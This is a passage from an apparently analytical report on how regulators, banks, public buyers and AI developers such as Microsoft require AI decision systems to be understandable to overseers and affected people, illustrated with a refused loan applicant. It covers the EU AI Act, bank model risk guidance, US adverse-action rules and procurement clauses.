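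The Court also suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which could work. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it would have helped the courier. If the officer had rerun the model with the card balance set to zero, instead of relying on a feature attribution, she would have seen that clearing the card wasn't enough. Rerunning the model takes seconds and doesn't require access to its internal workings.

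The Court ruled that a company can't refuse to provide information just because it considers it a trade secret. The company has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the right of the person affected, such as the courier, and decides how much she may see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

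This right is guaranteed only for decisions based solely on automated processing, but the courier's refusal had a loan officer's name on it. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The courier would therefore have a good argument if the officer refuses everyone above 20%. If the officer often departs from the score, that argument fails, but Article 86 should eventually help. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output even when a person makes them, though only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

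### What developers of general-purpose models owe

When the loan software includes a language model from another company, the bank depends on two developers. Article 53 of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as this language model, to give companies that build on it enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. According to Recital 101, these companies need to understand the model both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal obligations.

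The documentation requirements fall short of that aim. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and architecture, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't list error rates or known failures. A developer could complete every item without telling the loan software company that the model tends to misread irregular income.

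A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Companies that sign its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commit to keeping their documentation useful as markets and technology develop. They also commit to answering requests for further information that a customer needs to understand the model, normally within 14 days. A loan software company that asks about irregular income should therefore get an answer, within the limits of confidentiality.

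From December 2027, some suppliers will have stronger duties. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one legally becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Suppose the bank buys a general tool for summarising documents and starts using it to rank loan applicants. Under the amended Article 25, the tool's original developer would have to give the bank technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Annex XII does not include that last item. The Digital Omnibus also added fines for breaking this duty.

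However, the developer can avoid the duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use would be enough, and would cost far less than preparing a file on the product's failures. As a result, many general tools will probably carry such a sentence, and some customers will probably overlook it.

When a supplier's model is intentionally used in a high-risk product, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the product's developer needs. The loan software company could use this agreement to obtain test results on bank statements, if it has the bargaining power. The bank isn't a party to the agreement, so it depends on whatever the software company includes in its instructions.

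### What the standards will add

Technical standards are supposed to settle much of what the Act leaves open. The European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act unless the authorities show otherwise. Napolitano writes in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026) that the Act sets out what developers must achieve and the standards define how they can do it.

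Only one standard, EN 18286, had appeared in the Official Journal by early December 2026. It was listed in October and covers quality management, meaning the procedures a developer follows to keep its work in order. It can make a company more careful, but it does not set a minimum for how well anyone must understand a particular system. The next standard to attract attention is prEN 18283, a draft on bias that went out for public comment in October.

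The draft standard that matters most for intelligibility is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It could require developers to test a system with the people who will oversee it and record how many of its errors they catch. Or it could require only a list of features, such as an override button and a warning about automation bias, which would in practice make the checklist reading of Article 14 the law. In the meantime, national authorities can offer advice, as Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has done in its guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

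Companies strongly influence these choices. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight in the process leave them with considerable power. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised a similar concern in November, when she asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies drafting the standards work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Developers know best which tests are practical, but they have little reason to propose testing whether loan officers understand a product, because such a test would cost them money and might delay their sales.

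### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The act covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Companies that develop or use such systems must prepare a plan for human oversight and a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible. The Korean law is more direct than the EU's about explanations, since it lists what they should contain. But because of the feasibility limit, developers of the most opaque models might not have to provide explanations, even though their customers need them most.

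Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went further, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. It would have required developers to give deployers the documents they would reasonably need to understand a system's outputs and monitor it for discrimination. After an adverse decision, deployers would have had to tell the person the principal reasons, including how far the AI had contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Much like Articles 13 and 86, the 2024 text set separate requirements for informing the bank and the courier, but it included no test of whether either understood the information.

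California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions that let people ask about the logic of a system that made a significant decision about them. Businesses already using such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply to a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

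This makes legal duties depend on whether a particular person understands a system. An employer whose recruiters can't interpret a hiring score has to treat its decisions as automated, with the notices and rights that follow. The employer will initially judge whether its own recruiters understand the score, and the rules include no method for doing so. But if an applicant complains, the regulator can ask what the recruiter knew. Loan files are mostly outside these rules because a federal privacy law covers them. Since January 2026, a separate Californian law has imposed an ordinary disclosure requirement on developers of generative AI, who must publish a summary of their training data.

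In the United States, Congress in 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. A developer that makes its product reviewable can therefore avoid an expensive approval process, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the AI Act. But the developer doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review the basis for the recommendations or notice wrong advice.

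The second model is a US federal rule on certified health records software. Since January 2025, developers that supply predictive tools with this software have had to let users see 31 facts about each tool, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in outside tests. The requirement works like a compulsory model card inside the program that clinicians already use. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing it as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

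## What banks and public bodies require of the AI they use

Banks were checking their statistical models long before legislators began to regulate AI. Model risk management, as they call it, aims to avoid losses from models that are wrong or used for the wrong purpose. It comes closer than most AI law to requiring that a particular person understand a system, though that person is usually the validator and only occasionally the loan officer.

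### How a bank checks a model

When the bank buys the loan-scoring model, it first enters it in an inventory that lists each model's owner, approved uses and known limitations. It then rates how much the model matters, which under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) depends on how much business relies on the model's output and what the bank uses it for. A model that helps decide most of the bank's small-business loans would get a full review. For a model that forecasts one branch's cash needs, the bank might do little more than monitor its performance.

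The review starts with documentation of the model's purpose, the data and assumptions it rests on, and where it shouldn't be used. Validation follows, normally before anyone uses the model on real applicants. The validator needs to be independent enough of the people who built or chose the model to stay objective. They examine whether its design makes sense for the task (bankers call this conceptual soundness), compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

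A validator can find faults in a model by comparing its predictions with real results. Suppose the bank has lent to 400 self-employed people whose average predicted risk of default was 12%. The model therefore predicted 48 defaults, but only 30 borrowers defaulted. Chance alone would typically move the total by 6 or 7 (the square root of 400 × 0.12 × 0.88), so a gap of 18 probably reflects a fault in the model. This is evidence that the model overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people, at least those like the ones who got loans.

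Supervisors also expect "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise the model and get it changed where necessary. According to the Federal Reserve, those experts need the right knowledge, enough independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. A review does not count as effective challenge if the head of lending can simply ignore the validator's finding about self-employed borrowers.

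The earlier American guidance, SR 11-7 (2011), extended this questioning to the people who use a model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it says business areas should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense. This is an intelligibility standard for a lending department, for example, because staff can't question assumptions they don't know about. But it doesn't specify how much staff must understand, and a bank could meet it with one well-informed manager.

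### Where the vendor's secrecy stops the validator

The validator can compare scores with repayments on her own, but she needs the developer's help to assess the design. She may want to know why the developer ignored bankruptcies more than five years old, or whether "time in business" starts with the courier's registration or first tax return. The developer can reply that this is proprietary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may be reluctant to explain how a model works or how they trained it, and that banks generally can't afford to build their own large language models.

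SR 11-7 suggested that banks in this position rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In sensitivity analysis, the validator changes the inputs and watches the score. Trying ten values for each of the twenty facts in an application takes 200 runs if she changes one fact at a time. Trying every pair of facts takes 19,000, which is still manageable if the contract allows it, but trying every possible combination would take 10²⁰. She can therefore find out how the model reacts to a change in card balance, but she may miss a fault that appears only when four or five facts coincide.

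For benchmarking, she could train a simple regression on the bank's own past loans and read the files on which the two models' results differ most. This is a good way to find suspicious cases, but she won't learn from it who was in the developer's training data or which version of the model she will be testing next month.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents only partially understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Japanese supervisors accept that validation of such models may have to rest on the best information available, but under the standards of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, a third-party model that the firm doesn't fully understand is unfit for purpose. The Emirati rule could force many of the British firms in the survey to stop using some of their AI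 if it were applied to them literally.

### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The other two agencies are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but changes which banks should follow them and what happens to those that don't.

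The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, although a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models may need it too. They say it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner could object if a bank lost money through a scoring model that nobody had checked, but not merely because the bank had skipped a step in the guidance.

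The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a model it buys, as it would for its own, but the principles still apply. Sound practice includes "developing an understanding of the vendor model", including its design, development data and performance. The agencies don't explain how a validator should understand development data that the vendor won't share. They do accept that, for opaque models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design.

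The guidance says less about loan officers than about validators. It says that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations, and that managers affected by its results "may raise questions" about its methods. The 2011 version expected managers to be able to raise such questions, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary. The new version's paragraph on documentation is two sentences long and mostly about continuity and fixing problems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new version, also withdrew a 1997 guide for examiners on credit-scoring models.

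Generative AI and AI agents are outside the scope because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. In the courier's case, the scope would therefore include the neural network that produced the 31% but not the agent that read her bank statements and looked up the wrong firm. The agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls for the agent under its general risk management.

Reactions to this gap varied. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. It adds that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, so banks may doubt how voluntary its successor will be. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets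 the exclusion as a sign that no fixed framework could keep up, and notes that existing expectations about risk still apply.

In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. In July they had still not issued it, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

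The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions and other uses. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, but it covers the ordinary generative and agentic systems that banks already use. The OCC (2026) advises classifying a system by the consequences of failure rather than by its sophistication. A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

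Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework treats explainability as one of many factors in rating a system's risk. The framework also says that a person who monitors an agent instead of approving each action should have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". An officer with ten minutes to review a log of 400 entries arguably has the authority but not the practical ability. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no requirements for banks, so an examiner can raise this problem but cannot cite a rule that the bank has broken.

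### Canada's line on vendors, and other regulators

Canada took nearly the opposite approach. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all of these institutions, in proportion to their size and risk, and includes AI in its definition of a model.

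OSFI expects banks to consider explainability at several stages. The people who propose a model should consider how much explainability they need, and developers should have requirements for it that reflect the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. An independent review may then evaluate whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. Before launch, the bank should make sure that explanations reach the right people. OSFI also expects everyone with a stake in a model, including users such as the loan officer, to know its intended use and inherent limitations.

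OSFI lists "excessive overrides" among the reasons for retiring a model. If officers constantly overrule the score, the model may be bad, or they may not understand it. The bank can tell which only by checking how often the model was wrong in the cases they overruled.

Industry asked for concessions on bought models during the consultation and mostly didn't get them. In the letter that accompanied OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the regulator answered these requests one by one:

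| What firms raised | OSFI's answer |
|---|---|
| Vendors that won't share enough documentation | No accommodation; each institution must make sure it gets what it needs |
| Black-box models from third parties | No exception; the institution needs a framework for governing them |
| Time to validate a vendor's update after it goes live | No grace period, though a bank may allow limited use before validation under an exceptions policy |
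| A vendor whose product contains another company's model | The review should include models that feed into the product |
| Different expectations for generative AI | The same principles apply, whatever the type of algorithm |

Requiring banks to ask vendors for documents could matter more to developers than to banks. A small bank has little power over a large vendor, but if every federally regulated bank in Canada has to ask for the same documents, a vendor that refuses may lose the whole market. However, OSFI leaves each bank to negotiate for itself, and if the big banks accept limited documentation, the small ones will probably have to as well. OSFI's guideline also lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating controls or can justify using the model.

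The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority issued principles in 2023 under which, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, a model's merits and limitations should also be understood and communicated to its users. The authority defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to intelligibility. It treats a lack of explainability as a source of complexity, and therefore as a reason for closer scrutiny. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this slightly ironic, because such guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

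The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more willing to look for substitutes for explainability. Its 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise, suggests that insurers might deploy a complex system only together with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Where the risk is high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider a simpler model. If they still want a highly complex one, they should add measures such as better data management and human oversight. An insurer that followed these suggestions could still end up using a model that nobody can explain, with a person assigned to oversee it.

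### Accepting models that are hard to explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, want supervisors to face this choice openly. As a strict starting point, they suggest that for critical decisions supervisors could require either models that are explainable by design or several explanation methods for a black box. A bank that prefers a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than a simpler challenger model in a range of situations.

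They then propose that supervisors could make an exception for a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than traditional models, the shortfall is limited, and the bank adds safeguards. These could include frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, monitoring, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. The bank should also be ready to stop using the model quickly if a serious flaw appears.

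The argument for this is that forbidding a better model also harms people. If the black box can tell reliable self-employed borrowers from unreliable ones and the regression can't, a ban means refusing couriers who would have repaid, and it could also leave the bank with more bad loans.

A model can make fewer errors than another and still fail the performance test. The bank's network got 100 of 1,000 past applications wrong, and its regression got 105 wrong. If both models failed on the same 80, the network alone was wrong on 20 and the regression alone on 25. Chance would typically produce a difference of about √45, or nearly 7, between two equally good models, so a lead of 5 is not good evidence that the network is better. With ten times as many files and the same proportions, the lead would be 50 against a typical chance difference of 21. That is fairly convincing, but the network would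 still be better by only half a percentage point. "Unambiguously" and "significantly" are separate conditions, and a supervisor would have to decide how large a gain justifies using a model that people can't follow.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a Canadian report that takes a different view of the trade-off, noting that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. If they usually don't on loan data, as Rudin argues, few banks would qualify for the exception, so it would do little harm.

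The safeguards are the weaker part of the proposal. A stable model can make the same mistake about self-employed people every day. A bank that promises to stop using a flawed model has to notice the flaw first, and the defaults that could reveal it may take a year or more to occur. Human oversight adds little if the overseer can't tell when the model is wrong, and the explanation methods that might help her also have limits. The exception is only for models with a limited explainability gap, but nobody has a unit for measuring that gap.

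The Emirati rule avoids all this by excluding any bought model that the firm doesn't fully understand. It is also likely to exclude useful models, or to lead banks to claim an understanding they don't have. A supervisor could instead grant the exception only to a bank that has tested its own officers with the model and can show that they make better decisions with it, rather than to any bank that makes a general promise of human oversight.

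For models that help set a bank's capital, the funds of its own that absorb losses, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow hard-to-explain models only for some kinds of lending, or apply a stricter output floor. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method required 10 million euros of capital and the bank's model produced a figure of 6 million, the bank would still need 7.25 million. A floor of 85% would raise that to 8.5 million. The floor limits the damage a model can do even if nobody understands it. No equally simple floor can protect an individual applicant, because a loan is either granted or refused.

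### The reasons US lenders must give

American law gives applicants who are refused credit a right to specific reasons, however well the bank manages its models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down a complete application to send a notice within 30 days. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that this notice must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The Act covers business as well as consumer credit, so it would apply to a loan for a courier's van.

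The lender must state its principal reasons. It can't just tell the courier that she failed to reach the qualifying score, so "31%, and our limit is 20%" would break the rule. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so the lender can't give a plausible reason that had no effect on the score.

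The demands on intelligibility are much lower. A lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and the CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help. So the courier could receive a lawful letter that lists "card balance, time in business, loan amount". She could check these for mistakes, but she wouldn't know whether clearing her card would be enough to get the loan.

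Lenders also have some freedom in picking the principal reasons. A US lender might use a scorecard that awards points for each fact about an applicant, with more points for facts that suggest lower risk.

| Factor | Courier's points | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 20 | 45 | 38 |
| Time in business | 10 | 30 | 34 |
| Loan amount | 25 | 33 | 30 |

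She loses most on her card balance (25 points) when compared with all applicants, but most on her time in business (24 points) when compared with those who barely passed. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison. With only three factors, the letter would list them all, but with twenty, the choice of comparison could determine which four it lists. For a neural network, the lender also has to choose an explanation method, and different methods can give different reasons.

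The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders were responsible for proper adverse-action notices even when a third party supplied the model, so they couldn't excuse a poor notice by saying the vendor had withheld information. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned the checklist of sample reasons that many lenders copy into their letters. In the bureau's view, lenders using AI couldn't rely on the checklist if the real reasons weren't on it.

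The bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025 and now marks the second as archived. Lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on AI, but the underlying regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons. A lender would take a considerable risk by blaming its vendor for a vague letter.

A revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The first could still affect them indirectly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group. Under this reading, lenders have less reason to compare refusal rates between groups, which can reveal discrimination that no single notice would.

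### Rules for government departments

In 2019, Canada's federal government set rules for its own departments in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four impact levels. The department's duties increase with the level. At level I, the original directive required only a general explanation of common results, which could be posted on a website. At levels III and IV, the department had to give anyone refused a benefit a meaningful explanation with the decision, and a person had to make the final decision.

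The original directive also tied training to the level of impact, in unusual detail for a government rule. Staff needed documentation at level II, training courses at level III, and recurring courses at level IV. At level IV, the department also needed a way to verify that staff had completed the courses, though it had to check only attendance.

The directive went further on vendors than most banking guidance. When a department used proprietary software, the government had to keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as an audit or a court case. A similar right would help a bank's validator, although the government could use its own only when there was something to investigate. The government has amended the directive several times since 2019.

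The United Kingdom has put more emphasis on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool, with a short plain description and a longer technical section. The government made this mandatory for central departments in early 2024, but departments were slow to respond. There were only 33 records by January 2025, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised that number in March 2025. Calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of tools that departments should have recorded.

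A published record doesn't do much for the civil servant who uses the tool, and nobody has to test whether she understands it.

### Putting understanding into the contract

Public bodies buy much of their AI, so they can also set requirements before they pay. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that buyers usually let the vendor decide how people will interact with a system. If a contract requires only "transparency", the vendor decides what that means. Abbasi and colleagues propose that the buyer specify what must be explainable, to whom and at what stage. For the loan model, this might mean that the officer sees the reasons for each score on her screen before she decides.

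They turn an ethical principle into a requirement about interaction, and then into a clause. They distinguish three kinds of clause, which the last column applies to a city that runs a loan fund for small businesses and wants to buy the model.

| Kind of clause | What it does | In the city's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirement | Sets a minimum for every bidder | Officers can overrule any recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision |
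| Evaluation criterion | Helps compare bids | Officers try each product on the same old files, and bidders earn points if officers make better decisions |
| Acceptance condition | Has to be met before the system goes into use | Officers catch eight of the ten bad errors in forty files and wrongly overrule no more than four of the other thirty decisions |

The clause in the first row closely follows an example in the paper. This kind of clause is the easiest to write and check, but meeting it shows only that the button works. Abbasi and colleagues warn about controls that exist technically but can't be used in practice because the interface is poor or there is too little time. They recommend testing realistic scenarios with representative users before accepting a system. They don't propose pass marks, so the figures in the last row come from the forty-application test.

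An acceptance test also gives the vendor access to loan officers, since the city can lend its own for a day. If the officers fail the test, the city can withhold acceptance until the vendor improves the screen or the training.

Vendors would reasonably object that the result depends partly on the city's staff, and a company might not want its payment to depend on whether six officials are too tired to concentrate. The contract could address this by letting the vendor train the officials first and comparing their decisions with and without the system. Some vendors would still raise their prices or decline to bid, and a small city with only two bidders may not be able to insist on these terms.

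No one knows how often this would happen. Abbasi and colleagues derived their scheme from existing literature and left testing it to later research, so there is no evidence yet that such clauses improve oversight or that vendors will accept them.

They also want contracts to require notices to users when a system's behaviour changes after delivery, and an approval process for model updates. For the city, that could mean running the forty files again before each major new version goes live. An officer who had learned that the old version was too harsh on seasonal businesses would then find out whether the new one still is.

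## What AI developers have committed themselves to

A city that buys a scoring model can refuse to accept it until its officers pass a test. A developer could set itself the same condition without waiting for a customer or a legislator to demand it. Slogans don't reveal whether it has, because most large developers promise transparency or something close to it. Four questions about each commitment are more useful:

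1. Does it name the deployer or overseer who should understand the system?
2. Does it specify what that person must understand?
3. Does it require the developer to test this on people?
4. Does the release of the system depend on the result?

If the loan-scoring company writes on its website that its models are "transparent and explainable", the answer to all four questions is no. If it promises that loan officers will know when to distrust a score, two answers become yes. A promise to run the forty-application test before each sale would add a third. The company would get the fourth only by holding back a model when officers fail the test.

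### The early principles

*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) identified 24 companies that built their own AI and had publicly committed to principles for it. Five had done so only by joining the Partnership on AI. Of the 19 with their own statements, 18 named transparency or explainability in some form. The exception was Sage, which makes business software. Fairness was the only principle named more often, by all 19.

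Eight companies used both "transparency" and "explainability", and four, including SAP and Philips, used only "transparency". Google promised "relevant explanations" and Deutsche Telekom promised "no black boxes". Only Microsoft used "intelligibility", which it listed alongside transparency.

One word is weak evidence that Microsoft wanted something different. Of the 24 companies, 17 had joined the Partnership on AI, whose tenets included "understandability". De Laat also notes that the usual words are very broad. A company that promises explainability might mean describing how a model produced a prediction, listing the facts that mattered, or giving a counterfactual. It could do any of these without deciding whether the explanation is for an engineer, a loan officer or a courier.

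De Laat then examined what the companies did and concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, above all by developing software tools and releasing them for free. Such tools make it easier to produce reasons, but they don't ensure that people understand those reasons. Practitioners who used tools of this kind to look for six planted problems missed most of them.

In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) compared 112 AI ethics documents from companies, governments and non-governmental organisations. The documents came from 25 countries and were published between 2016 and mid-2019. The researchers scored each one on 25 topics, giving 0 if a topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive treatment. The companies' documents covered fewer topics than the others, engaged less with law, and were drafted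 with less outside participation. They tended to emphasise problems that appear to have a technical fix, such as algorithmic bias and transparency.

That emphasis may help explain why transparency is so common in company principles. Engineers can add a documentation page or a chart of reasons to a product, but a loan officer's understanding also depends on her training and how much time she has for each file. However, the scores measure attention to a topic, not commitment to it, since a single clear sentence in a one-page code counted as substantive.

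### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

The main counterexample is the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft (2022) wrote for its own product teams. It sets out goals, each with a list of requirements, and three of the goals concern what people understand.

Goal A5, on human oversight and control, applies to all of Microsoft's AI systems. The product team has to identify the people who will operate, oversee and control the system. Those people must be able to understand:

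- what the system is for
- how to interact with it effectively
- how to interpret its behaviour
- when and how to override or interrupt it
- how to stay aware of automation bias.

The list resembles the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but Microsoft is much clearer about testing. The team must define a method for evaluating whether people can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use". It then sets release criteria and runs the evaluation on a near-final version of the system.

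Goal T1, "System intelligibility for decision making", covers systems meant to inform decisions by or about people, so it would apply to a loan-scoring model. The team must evaluate whether the people who make the decisions, and the people subject to them, can interpret the relevant outputs "reasonably well". A Microsoft team that built the courier's model would have to test it on applicants as well as loan officers. It might show twenty self-employed people a refusal and ask them what it means and what they could do about it. None of the laws and supervisory rules for lenders clearly requires such testing.

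Microsoft recommends that user researchers design these evaluations. It also recommends a toolkit of explanation methods that may help. The team must find out whether people can interpret the output, but may choose how to help them do so. Leaving that choice open seems right, since such explanations have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

The answer to the first three questions is therefore yes for both goals. The fourth depends on what happens when people fail. Under both A5 and T1, a team whose system misses a release criterion must consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and write a plan for how "the gap will be managed until it can be closed". If the system is a "Sensitive Use", Microsoft's category for high-impact systems, the team must also consult the company's central Office of Responsible AI. Neither goal requires the team to hold back the product.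 In the post that introduced the rules, Microsoft described the goals as outcomes that teams "must strive to secure" and the requirements as steps that they must take, which include running the test but not passing it.

If the team wants officers to catch eight of the ten bad errors in forty files and they catch five, it could plan a warning on the screen, an extra hour of training and a better display in the next version, and then release the model on schedule. The reviewers could object, since the team has to update its impact assessment and go over it with them before each new release stage. A strict reviewer could in practice make passing the test a condition of release, while a lenient one could accept the plan.

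Microsoft sets stricter requirements for other failures. Under goal A3, a system must be fit for each of its intended uses. If the evidence doesn't support a use, the team can close the gap, discontinue the system, or stop advertising that use and tell current customers about the problem. It must also revise the documentation and publish it to customers. Under goal F1, the team must inform customers about any demographic groups for which the system may perform below the minimum. When a system fails a test of intelligibility, the plan is the only document Microsoft specifically requires, and neither A5 nor T1 calls for showing it to customers. The bank would therefore learn that the model works badly for older applicants, but it might not learn that officers had misread the scores unless the team listed this among the system's limitations.

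A customer could argue that a decision aid is unfit for its purpose if the people using it to make decisions can't interpret it, in which case the stricter rule would apply. This reading is sensible, but a product team trying to meet a launch date has little reason to suggest it.

Teams could also meet the wording of these goals without learning much. Each team defines its own metrics and pass marks, and "reasonably well" has no fixed meaning. A team could count how many users say they found the output clear, although people's ratings of their own understanding poorly predict what they do. Whether Goal T1 applies also depends on the intended use. A general language model that Microsoft offers for drafting and summarising might fall outside it even if a bank later uses the model to rank applicants.

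Goal A5 has an exception for cases where Microsoft doesn't control the oversight. If the loan software contains a Microsoft model but another company makes it, that company controls the screen and the bank employs the officers. The Microsoft team may then give those companies guidance on how to evaluate oversight instead of evaluating it itself. Microsoft requires customers who build applications with its AI services to have strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, including an application's decisions. These controls act on the software, so officers could still misread the scores even if the controls were excellent.

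Goal T2 covers people who choose a system or build on it, such as the bank's managers and its validator. The team must publish documentation of the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy so that these people "can understand the system", but nobody has to check whether they do. This is strange because the validator has the strongest claim to understand the model, yet the team has to test the officer's understanding and not hers.

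### What changed in the new version

Microsoft has since rewritten these rules so that they could adapt more easily to new technology and regulation, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). The new version has core requirements that always apply and extra ones for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft's public principles still include transparency, which the page *Principles and approach* states as "AI systems should be understandable".

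Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes two chapters, one for Microsoft as a developer and one for Microsoft as a deployer. The deployer chapter is new and applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, either for its own staff or in its websites and products.

When Microsoft's teams use a system that someone else developed, they study the original developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own planned use, and record any remaining risks and their reasons for going ahead. They design the experience "so users interpret outputs correctly" and discourage inappropriate reliance. They also guide and train the people who monitor the application, and make sure that someone can override or halt it.

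The chapter names both users and overseers and gives a fair idea of what they need to know. Microsoft describes teams designing for correct interpretation, training people for oversight and monitoring the application after launch, but it describes no test of whether users interpret the outputs correctly. The expectations for suppliers are also mild. Teams "may" assess whether an application supports human oversight, which is less than a bank would want to require of a company selling it a credit model.

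### Evidence that Microsoft follows its rules

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 cases of what it calls Sensitive Uses, a category that includes uses with consequential effects on a person's life opportunities. A loan-scoring system would very probably be one of these. Nearly 30% of the cases were custom systems for particular customers, and about 10% of those, or roughly 13, were for financial services. Some of these may well have informed decisions about people like the courier.

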